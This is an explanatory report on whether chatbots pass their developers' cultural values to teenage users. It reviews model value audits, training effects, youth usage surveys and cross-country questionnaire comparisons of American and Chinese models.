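# Do AI Models Pass Their Cultural Values to Young Users? The Evidence from Audits, Experiments, Surveys and Companion Chatbots

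## What it would take for a model's values to reach a young user

A large language model ("model" for short) is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Training leaves a model with leanings, such as towards personal choice over family duty, or towards one government's account of an event over another's. Teenagers in many countries now talk to chatbots about homework, news and private troubles. Most of the leading models come from the United States or China, so many of these teenagers use a foreign company's model. Value transmission occurs when using a model causes a lasting shift in a user's values, attitudes or beliefs towards those the model expresses.

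In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three American models to advise users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas. In one, a student is failing the second year of a degree and must choose between their own wishes and those of their parents, who warn that leaving would humiliate the family. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion, which Jeripity Venkata estimated from the World Values Survey, a series of national polls. For Japan, it was 0.43 points more collectivist.

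The 0.76 figure is less reliable than it looks. Each dilemma is compared with a single survey question, and on the question about authority China scores exactly 1.00 and Mexico exactly 5.00. A national average can only reach the end of a scale if everybody gives the same answer, so the conversion probably exaggerated the differences between countries. The raw scores are easier to trust. Advice to an American averaged 4.23, while advice to an Indian averaged close to the balanced midpoint, between 2.93 and 3.15 depending on the language and on whether the prompt named the country. The models did adjust to the user, though perhaps not enough to match local opinion.

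### Five links

No teenager took part in that test. Five things have to be true for the chatbot to change the values of the girl in India, and different kinds of research address each one.

| Link | What has to be true | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | The model favours some values over others | Audits, in which researchers put set questions to a model and score the answers |
| Answer | The lean shows in the replies this user gets | Audits with realistic requests in several languages; records of real conversations |
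| Exposure | She meets it often enough to matter | Surveys of users; usage records |
| Change | Her own view moves because of it | Experiments that assign people at random to use a model or not |
| Persistence | The move lasts and spreads to other questions | Repeat measurements weeks or months later, on new topics |

Strong evidence for one link cannot make up for a missing one. Even the first two links, which sound like the same thing, need separate evidence. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight models standard questionnaires about values. They then measured the probability each model assigned to prewritten replies to everyday requests, after human raters had helped establish which value each reply expressed. Two questionnaires ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74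 (1 would be the same order, 0 no relation). The average correlation between questionnaires and everyday replies was only about 0.3. This seems to be partly because questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, so a model can produce the agreeable answer. The study tested fixed replies rather than free conversation, but the result is reason enough not to treat a questionnaire score as a description of what the girl will see.

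The values a model expresses to a young user also depend on who she appears to be. In an example from *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a set of test scenarios about conflicting duties, the user has to choose between scientific work and an annual family celebration. The model chose the work for a White or Black user, citing self-direction, but chose the family for an Asian or Hispanic user, citing benevolence and tradition. A foreign-built model may therefore give a young user a stereotype of her own culture, which is a different problem from passing on the developer's culture.

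Language matters too, though its effect can be subtler than a change of verdict. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026 by Claude's maker, Anthropic, draws on 309,815 real conversations in twenty languages. Once the task, the topic and the values users expressed are accounted for, Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic. They were most rigorous, meaning most ready to challenge and correct, in English and Russian. The girl might get more encouragement for the design course in Hindi and more hard questions about it in English.

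### How a model is made, and where values get in

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict text from a huge, mostly web-based collection. Nobody writes values into the model at this stage, but it can easily reproduce views and habits of argument that are common in the collection. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish, the next most common language, at 6.0%. Developers filter and reweight what they collect, so these are not the shares in any model's training text. Governments also shape the collection. Where a state forbids local media to criticise it, less criticism exists in that country's language for a model to learn from. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, gives this as part of the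 reason why the same political question can get very different answers in two languages.

A pretrained model can continue text but does not converse well. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and this is where the developer makes deliberate choices. Anthropic says that it chooses a set of preferred behaviours and trains Claude to produce outputs that fit them, but that it cannot be certain the model will keep to them. Usually the model first learns from example requests paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, which is called preference training.

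Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked several small open models value-laden questions throughout both steps. Most of the change in the models' answers came early in fine-tuning. When the researchers trained one model on WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of the training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written task instructions, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, while that of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration. The neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, whose cautious answers fill WildChat.

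Preference training then changed the model's stances fairly little. The shifts on abortion, immigration and climate change were 0.2 or smaller, except for one method that reached 0.27 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs, in which the better and worse answers usually express the same values. When they wrote pairs whose answers differed in values, preference training did move the model's stances. They did not try to isolate the effect of pretraining, so their results don't show whether the web or the developer matters more.

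Post-training can also exaggerate a majority opinion in the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American poll questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. When 70% of the answers came from one group, for example, the model typically sided with that group more than 70% of the time on questions covered in training. It also leaned toward that group, though less strongly, on questions outside the training set. Having the model reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, but the model still leaned toward the group.

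Developers often train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. In these experiments, the students picked up the teacher's leanings even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A chatbot with a local name and owner could therefore carry foreign leanings if its makers trained it on a foreign model's outputs.

Values enter last through the developer's standing instructions, a text that the model receives before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. Any company that builds an app on another company's model can write its own. In one experiment, researchers instructed the model to act as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". A companion app could instruct the same model to be affectionate and take the user's side. Jeripity Venkata's test used no standing instructions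 and no earlier conversation, which makes the models easier to compare but their answers less like those of a finished product.

### Values, attitudes and beliefs

The girl's question mixes three things that are easy to confuse. How much she cares about independence compared with family tradition is a matter of values. Her opinion of engineering colleges is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. Her idea of what designers earn is a factual belief, which can be wrong. A chatbot might change her decision by correcting her figure for designers' pay, without changing her values. Her values could also change without affecting what she does. *Values and value-related responses in early adolescence*, a study of school pupils in Malta, notes that whether people act on their values also depends on circumstances, competing motives and the chance to act.

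Most of the research on values relies on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Understanding values*, he treats values as desirable goals that apply across situations and that each person ranks by importance. He distinguishes ten and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence, which is concern for other people's welfare (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism sits between openness and self-enhancement. The circle also divides into a personal half (openness and self-enhancement) and a social half (conservation and self-transcendence), and the girl's dilemma is a conflict between the two.

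To place someone on the circle, researchers show them short portraits of people and ask how similar they are to each one, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The researchers then usually subtract the person's own average rating, because some people rate everything high and only the ranking of values matters. One drawback is that if the person's achievement score rises, another score must fall, even when they care about that other value as much as before.

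### How big is a shift?

Experimenters usually report an effect size, written d: the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Say that teenagers who have used a chatbot score 0.4 points higher on personal focus, on the six-point scale, than teenagers who have not, and that the standard deviation is 0.84. Then

d = 0.4 / 0.84 ≈ 0.48.

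By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.48 puts the average chatbot user above roughly 68% of the comparison group. With a standard deviation of 1.6, the same 0.4-point difference would give a d of only 0.25. The figures in the example are close to those in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which measured a shift in American adults just after a chatbot conversation. That shift had largely disappeared by the next task. Effect size doesn't measure persistence, which is the share of the initial change that remains days or years later.

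### What each kind of study can show

Audits test models without users, so they can't show whether a model changes anyone's values. They can show that a model favors certain values and, when the questions are realistic, that this affects its answers, but a user may ignore the advice, argue with it or have already agreed with it. Rahman and colleagues make this point about audits as a whole, and Anthropic says its conversation study did not measure the impact on users.

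Surveys collect data from users, but it is hard to establish cause from them. If a poll found that teenagers who spend hours a day with chatbots rank self-direction higher than those who hardly use them, the chatbots may be responsible. It is just as possible that independent-minded teenagers prefer to ask a machine rather than their parents, or that city life and English-language schooling encourage both the habit and the value. Age could also explain the link. According to *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, young people's priorities move towards self-enhancement and openness to change during adolescence anyway. If older teenagers also use chatbots more, a poll will show a link between chatbot use and these values even if the chatbots had no influence. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* makes the same general point that one-off surveys are poorly suited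 to separating the effects of ageing, generation and life events.

Following the same teenagers for several years is better because it shows whether they used the model before they held the values. Without a comparison group, though, researchers can't separate the model's influence from the changes that come with growing up.

Random assignment solves most of this problem. If chance decides who uses the model, the groups should not differ on average in anything else, so a gap between them afterwards is an effect of the model. These experiments are less realistic, though, since most are short and set the topic for the participants. The result also depends on what the comparison group does. A chatbot may look influential when that group gets no advice at all, but unremarkable when it uses a search engine or talks to an opinionated relative.

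### Why adolescence might matter

Political scientists have long suspected that people form their outlook in the "impressionable years" of adolescence and early adulthood and then mostly keep it. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?* (la Roi, van Alebeek and van der Meer, 2025) tested this idea with two Dutch surveys, one of adults and one of secondary-school pupils aged twelve and over, that questioned the same people every year between 2018 and 2022. Adults' trust in politics changed from year to year but tended to return to a personal baseline, while changes in pupils' trust were more likely to last. *The Social Nature of Political (Dis)Interest* likewise describes adolescence as the period when political interest and much of personal identity form.

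Trust in politics is an attitude, however, and the evidence on values is less clear-cut. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports that values are least stable in childhood, when they can change within months, and that they keep developing through adolescence and young adulthood. Conservation values may even be steadier in the teenage years than just after them. The political findings don't all agree either. *What drives European solidarity?* cites one Dutch study in which younger people's attitudes were more stable than older people's.

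It is reasonable to suspect that teenagers are especially open to a model's values, but none of these studies tested this with a chatbot. Openness could also make the influence short-lived, since a girl who adopts a model's view at fifteen may replace it with a teacher's or a friend's at sixteen. A direct test would give teenagers and adults the same conversations and question both groups again months later.

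## Surveys of young users: how much they use chatbots and how far they trust them

Surveys measure exposure, the third of the five links, meaning whether young people use chatbots, how often and for what. Most of the surveys published in 2026 found that a large majority of teenagers have used one. Their estimates of how many teenagers treat a chatbot as a friend vary widely, mainly because their questions differ.

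### How many use chatbots

The polling company Gallup ran the largest of these surveys, questioning more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In the United States, Canada and Britain, only about 20% of young people used AI daily, and nearly half had used it at most a few times in the past month. The daily share was almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. Much of the other survey evidence comes from English-speaking countries, so it may understate how much young people elsewhere use these tools.

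In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. It found that 81% of children who use the internet had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Ofcom rounds this figure in the title of *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

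In a report published that May, Ofcom (2026) had put AI use among 8- to 17-year-olds at 56%. Use probably grew between the two surveys. However, according to Telecompaper, the 81% covers ages 11 to 17, and leaving out the youngest children would raise the figure even if use had not grown.

Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Of these children, 78% had used an assistant such as ChatGPT, marketed mainly for tasks, but only 8% had used a companion app such as Character.AI, marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance. About 16% of all the children used one of these tools at least daily.

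For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France at the end of 2025. Daily use was 46% in Brazil, 36% in the United States and 20% in France. The American figure is well above Gallup's, probably in part because this survey included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot.

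In a survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's online safety, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13.

| Survey | Who answered | Any use | Advice or news | Friendship or company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Gault | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22, 16 countries | 82% had looked something up | 68% had asked for advice | 33% had used AI as a companion |
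| Ofcom, autumn 2026 | 2,004 children aged 8–17, UK | 81% in six months | – | 9% of users, for company or someone to talk to |
| Herbert and colleagues | 1,950 children aged 10–17, Australia | 78% had used an assistant | 33% of users, advice on what to do; 28% of users, news | 8% had used a companion app; 17% of users had chatted or "hung out" with a chatbot |
| Bickham and colleagues | About 2,850 chatbot users aged 13–17, US, Brazil, France | Users only | Over 30% in the US and Brazil often asked advice on some topics; 10–15% in France | Often used a chatbot to socialise: 30% US, 34% Brazil, 13% France |

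### Advice and news

Overall usage figures overstate young users' exposure to chatbots' values because they include uses such as explaining photosynthesis, where a chatbot has little opportunity to express a value. It has much more opportunity when it advises a teenager on a quarrel with her parents or summarises an election.

In an Australian survey, 83% of the children who had used a chatbot had asked it for information or an explanation, 33% had asked for advice on what to do in a situation, and 28% had asked about news or world events. When children who had never used a chatbot are included, the shares fall to roughly 26% for advice and 22% for news. Users aged 16 and 17 were more likely to have asked for advice (38%) than those aged 10 to 12 (29%).

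Even these figures overstate regular use for advice, because they count a child who asked once the same as one who asks every evening. Herbert and colleagues asked how often children used chatbots, but not for each purpose separately, so a daily user might use them only for maths homework.

Bickham and colleagues provide more useful evidence because they asked which uses were frequent. In all three countries, far more teenagers frequently used chatbots to look up answers than to socialise. In Brazil, 82% looked up answers "often" or "almost always" and 34% socialised that often; in France, the figures were 70% and 13%. More than 30% of American and Brazilian teenagers frequently sought advice on topics such as health and planning for college, which is close to the dilemma of the Indian student choosing a degree. In France, only 10 to 15% frequently sought advice on any topic. Teenagers with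 access to much the same technology can evidently differ a great deal in how often they consult it about personal decisions.

### What counts as a companion

Estimates of the share of young people who have an AI companion range from under a tenth to nearly three-quarters. Some of this variation reflects real differences between countries and ages, but most of it probably comes from differing definitions of "AI companion".

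The Australian 8% is the share of children who have opened an app marketed as a companion, whatever they did there. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* uses a much broader definition. That survey, of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 according to the news site Futurism, described companions to respondents as something you can chat to about your day, your interests "or anything on your mind". The wording, which Michael Robb set out in a presentation of the results, excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. A teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about football could still reasonably have answered yes.

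Other surveys combine several purposes in one figure. NPR reports that the mental health charity JED Foundation surveyed 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds used AI both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That figure would count a pupil who used AI for schoolwork and asked it for help calming down before an exam. In Britain, the youth charity OnSide surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 and found that two in five turned to AI for "advice, company or support", according to Gizmodo's *An Alarming Number of Teens Say They Turn To AI For Company*. Advice is by far the most common of those three uses in other surveys, so this figure doesn't show how many young people treat AI as a friend.

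The figures are lower for questions specifically about using AI for company or conversation. Ofcom's May report found that 11% of British children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Its autumn survey found that 9% of child users had turned to a chatbot for company or someone to talk to, or about 7% of all the children if the 81% usage figure covers the full age range. The wording also changed between the surveys, so the lower figure doesn't establish a decline.

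The choice makes a large difference within the Australian sample. Of the children surveyed, 8% had used a companion app, but 54% of chatbot users had used some chatbot for a personal purpose, which could be anything from asking about physical health to flirting. Only 45% of those who had used a companion app reported using it for any of the personal purposes listed. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some children were reluctant to admit to such uses, or that the list missed things children do with these apps.

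Surveys of adults have also moved towards counting purposes. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) asked American users of general chatbots whether they had used AI for any of several companionship purposes in the past six months, and found that 27% of adults who use the internet had done so. Regulators face the same difficulty when they draft rules, and Tech Policy Press says that what they are trying to regulate keeps changing.

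A useful survey of value transmission would record both what young people use a chatbot for and which product they use. The purpose indicates whether a conversation touches on anything personal. The product matters because a companion app and a homework app can give the same model different standing instructions.

### What young people mean by trust

Surveys use "trust" for at least two different things: believing what a chatbot says, and feeling comfortable telling it something.

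The most direct figure on whether young users believe AI comes from Ofcom's May report. According to the technology site DIGIT, 40% of British AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as one written by a human. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines teenagers who trust AI more with those who see no difference, including any who distrust all journalism equally. The question was also hypothetical, so respondents were not judging an actual article.

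Bickham and colleagues asked teenagers to describe a chatbot they used often. At least two-thirds called it logical, accurate or warm, and about three-quarters in the United States and France called it nonjudgmental. Teenagers who found a chatbot unreliable have presumably stopped using it, so these ratings reflect the views of satisfied users more than those of teenagers in general.

Some young people find chatbots easier to confide in than people. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This is a low bar, since most people have a relative they would rather not confide in. Internet Matters (2025), a British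 online safety organisation, asked a stricter question and found that only 15% of child chatbot users would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person. In Australia, 10% of users said they used one because they wanted to talk without being judged.

People can feel at ease with a chatbot without being mistaken about what it is. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) summarises an Emotional AI Lab survey of teenagers aged 13 to 18 who use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. Most of them (56%) believed that AI companions can think or understand, but 77% rejected the idea that they can feel. A teenager might take advice from a chatbot she thinks is intelligent without thinking that it cares about her. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young users were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high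 or low one, though almost half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with only 12% of Polish users.

A chatbot's influence should also depend on whether the user hears from anyone else. More than half of the teenagers in each country that Bickham and colleagues studied had also asked parents or peers about the same topics. However, 46% of British 16- to 24-year-olds had used AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health, according to BACP, the professional body for counsellors and psychotherapists. Both findings could be true, since a teenager may be happy to ask her parents about college but not about anxiety. She would then be least likely to hear advice from anyone besides the chatbot on private subjects.

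### Whose models, and in which language

Any claim about foreign influence depends on which models young people use. Herbert and colleagues found that 70% of all Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used ChatGPT, 20% Gemini, 20% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI. Of the nine assistants named in the results, eight are American and one, DeepSeek, is Chinese. Only 3% of the children had ever used DeepSeek, and 1% had used it in the previous four weeks.

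Nearly every Australian child who uses an assistant therefore uses a foreign-built one, almost always an American one. If Chinese models favour their government's account of events, few of these children would encounter that bias by using a Chinese assistant. American biases could reach far more of them, but Australia already shares a language and a lot of television with the United States, so it is a poor place to look for a cultural gap. The situation could be quite different in India or Brazil, so the Australian shares should not be applied there.

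Even in Australia, product names don't always show which model children are using. An app can run on another company's model without its users knowing, and Ofcom found that many British children did not appear to distinguish between AI tools. Records of use would be more reliable than children's memory of brands.

It is even harder to tell from these results what language young people use with chatbots. This matters because a model's answers can vary with the language. About 19% of Australian children speak a language other than English at home, and 48% of chatbot users had used one for translation, but neither figure measures which language a child uses to ask for advice. Bickham and colleagues surveyed teenagers in English, French and Portuguese, but those teenagers may use a different language with a chatbot.

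### What the answers leave out

All these figures are self-reported, and some young people have reasons not to answer candidly. The Australian researchers recruited children through their parents, but only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion app knew about it. Herbert and colleagues warn that children may under-report companion use because their parents don't know about it and because people look down on it.

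The sample also came from a commercial online panel, whose members have agreed to receive survey invitations. Quotas and weighting matched it to the population on age, gender, region and other characteristics, but they cannot correct for any difference in outlook between families who join panels and families who don't. In countries where fewer people have good internet access, online surveys probably miss the least connected young people, which would inflate the usage figures.

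The most serious gap is the lack of data on what users believed before they started using chatbots. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but its researchers said they could not determine which led to the other. Self-reported influence raises the same problem. In a survey by Bickham and colleagues, 59% of the American and Brazilian teenagers surveyed said AI advice had helped them make informed decisions. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have heard a good argument for what they already meant to do. Telling them apart would require a record of what each teenager intended before asking.

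## Values questionnaires given to models: which societies their answers resemble

Researchers usually test which country's values a model favours by giving it a questionnaire that social scientists wrote for people and checking which country's answers its own resemble. These audits address the first of the five links, the lean. Most find that models answer more like people in rich Western countries. Researchers disagree about how well such answers predict the advice a teenager would get.

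### How a questionnaire audit works

Many audits take their questions from the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion and migration. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Another common source is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how well 36 statements describe them, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

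The researcher asks the model one question at a time and tells it to reply only with a number. A model can answer differently each time, so the researcher repeats each question and averages the replies. The researcher then standardises the ratings by subtracting each respondent's own average, as in studies of people's values, and dividing by the standard deviation of that respondent's ratings.

In this invented example, a model and two people rate how justifiable three actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The standardised ratings are in brackets.

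| Action | Model | American respondent | Chinese respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8 (1.41) | 9 (1.36) | 5 (0.46) |
| Hitting a child as punishment | 2 (−0.71) | 4 (−0.34) | 6 (0.93) |
| Stealing | 2 (−0.71) | 2 (−1.02) | 1 (−1.39) |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two such patterns match. For each action, multiply the two standardised ratings, then add up the products. Finally, divide by the two lists' lengths multiplied together, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. For three standardised ratings, this always means dividing by 3:

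Model and American: (1.41 × 1.36 + 0.71 × 0.34 + 0.71 × 1.02) / 3 ≈ 0.96

Model and Chinese respondent: (1.41 × 0.46 − 0.71 × 0.93 + 0.71 × 1.39) / 3 ≈ 0.33

A score of 1 means the same pattern, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite pattern. The measure does not reflect how strict a respondent is overall, so someone who answered 4, 1 and 1 would match the model perfectly despite finding divorce much harder to justify.

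### Chinese models, American answers

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, used this measure to test whether models share the values of the country where they were made. They tested ten American models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and ten Chinese ones, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Ernie and Kimi. They gave each model the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are justifiable. The human answers came from 1,032 people for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 5,165 for the World Values Survey questions, roughly half from each country.

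The researchers asked every question 20 times in each of six conditions. They used English and Chinese versions of the questionnaire, and in each language they tested the model with no stated nationality, with a Chinese persona and with an American persona. A persona is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person.

The models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents on both questionnaires, wherever their developers were based. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to American respondents was on average 0.30 higher than to Chinese respondents. That gap was only 0.03 narrower for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and there was no sign that a model's origin affected it.

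Prompting in Chinese did not close the gap, since the 0.30 figure compares Chinese respondents with answers the models gave in Chinese. Across all the conditions, matching the language to the respondents raised similarity by about 0.04 on the survey and 0.02 on the moral questionnaire. Matching the persona had effects of about 0.04 and 0.01, respectively.

Chinese and American respondents differed on a few subjects. Models and Americans considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the difference came from care, which models and Americans rated above everything else and Chinese respondents rated about average. Haslett and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models harmless may explain the high care scores. They also point to the large share of English text online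 and to training one model on another's output, but did not test any of these explanations.

The 0.30 figure comes from only fifteen of the twenty models, because the other five refused to answer certain survey questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable. The moral questionnaire also distinguishes poorly between Chinese people and Americans, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Even so, all twenty models leaned towards Americans much more strongly than those Chinese averages did. The 19 survey questions leave out political regimes, a subject on which Chinese models may behave quite differently.

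"American" may also be too specific a label, since a model that answered like a Swede would probably look American in a comparison with only two countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an audit that compared five GPT models' answers with surveys from many countries and found that they resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Researchers often call this a WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) skew. Naming a country in the prompt brought later GPT versions' answers closer to local opinion for 71–81% of countries, but did not remove the skew.

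### Why other studies found Chinese models more collectivist

Some studies have concluded that models' values do resemble those of their home country. Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, compared four Chinese and four American models in two ways, one of which was to have them rate statements from 1 to 7. On these ratings, the Chinese models scored higher on all nine cultural dimensions, including some with little in common, such as assertiveness and kindness to others. One of them, GLM-4, averaged above 5 on every dimension. Karinshak and colleagues attributed this mostly to how each model uses a rating scale, the distortion that standardising removes.

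They trusted the other test more, which had 900 open questions. The models answered each in a few sentences, and a panel of models scored the answers. In one question, a professor can give a bonus point to each student who completes a course evaluation, or to the whole class if enough students do. All four American models chose the individual reward, while three of the four Chinese models chose the group reward. Chinese models averaged 5.10 out of 7 on loyalty to one's family or organisation, and American models averaged 4.51.

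This does not contradict Haslett and colleagues, who measured how close models are to people rather than how far apart the two groups of models are. Karinshak and colleagues also give scores from a survey of people published in 2004, and on gender equality these agree with the later study. Chinese models averaged 6.23, compared with 5.06 for people in the United States and 3.68 for people in China. On group loyalty, American respondents scored higher than Chinese ones, 5.77 to 5.09, which is the reverse of the difference between the models.

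The comparison also doesn't separate the influence of a model's origin from that of the language used, because the American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese. Haslett and colleagues tested every model in both languages, which makes the two influences easier to separate.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached a stronger conclusion on weaker evidence. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Each country's models seemed to follow that country's values. However, the main comparison included only the statements on which the American and Chinese models had answered differently, which was bound to make the two groups look further apart.

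The scores for all the relevant statements are less striking. On a scale from −2 (collectivist) to 2 (individualist), GPT scored 0.15 and Llama 0.35 in English, while DeepSeek and Qwen each scored 0.13 in Chinese. DeepSeek also resembled the American models in its low acceptance of hierarchy. With only two models per country, one unusual model can change the result.

An older comparison, also of two American and two Chinese models, had only 30 Chinese university students as its human sample and, as Haslett and colleagues point out, treated them as a stand-in for Westerners. Chinese models are probably somewhat more collectivist than American ones on some questions, especially in open answers, but the best evidence still puts them closer to American than to Chinese opinion overall.

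### Other languages and countries

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four newer models: the Chinese Qwen3-235B and the American Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They asked the models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, in seven languages, and compared the answers with opinion in thirteen countries, including Egypt, India, Kenya and Mexico. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' English answers typically differed from local opinion by 0.31 to 0.37. The researchers then measured how much various prompts reduced that difference.

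| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| Model told the user's country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model told to answer as a person from that country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Model told to predict a local person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

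A negative number means the answers moved further from local opinion. Asking in Hindi or Arabic therefore brought the answers almost no closer to local opinion, and mentioning the user's country helped only a little more. Most of the models could predict local opinion better than they reflected it when talking to a local user. Some users may prefer this, since a girl in Jordan who asks about her career is not necessarily asking what the average Jordanian thinks. The improvements were largest on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

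Language may matter more when a question is vague. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, had six models rate moral dilemmas in nine languages, including Swahili, Thai and Bengali. Some dilemmas stated that an institution was failing, while others only hinted at it. Ratings varied across languages about as much for the explicit dilemmas as for private ones, such as deceiving a friend, but clearly more for the vaguer ones. Models were more tolerant of some rule-breaking in Hindi and Bengali than in Danish and Japanese.

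The evidence for this is mixed. The main planned test, which directly compared the vague and explicit versions, was not statistically significant. The differences between languages matched differences in corruption, rule of law and press freedom only after Powdthavee excluded Chinese from the analysis. If the pattern is real, questionnaires could miss it, because their items usually name the subject, while a teenager describing a problem at school may not.

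### Answers that change with the format

The main objection to questionnaire audits is that a model's answers depend heavily on how the researcher asks. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often moved by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries (0.114). In an audit that uses only one format, a trivial formatting choice could therefore affect the result as much as a real cultural difference.

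Forced choices cause a related problem. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose which human lives to save and reported that it valued them differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for eleven countries with a "no preference" option, and GPT-4o chose that option every time. When they removed it, a ranking of countries reappeared. The forced ranking may still reveal something about the model, but it poorly predicts what GPT-4o would tell a user who allows a neutral answer.

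Even the way a model picks its words can determine whether its answers resemble those of a Western country or those of no country at all. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions to four small open models in English, German and Czech. When one of them, Mistral, reasoned before answering and drew its words at random from the likely ones, as chatbots usually do, its average squared difference from American opinion was 0.022. When it always took the most probable word instead, the difference was 0.188. By the same measure, the difference between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and between Germany and Iran it is 0.069.

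A good average match can also be misleading, because a model can come close to the average American on each question without its answers fitting together like any real population's. People's opinions on different questions are related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how far these relationships in each model's answers differed from those in people's. For Mistral's best average match, the difference was 1.62, while the differences between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

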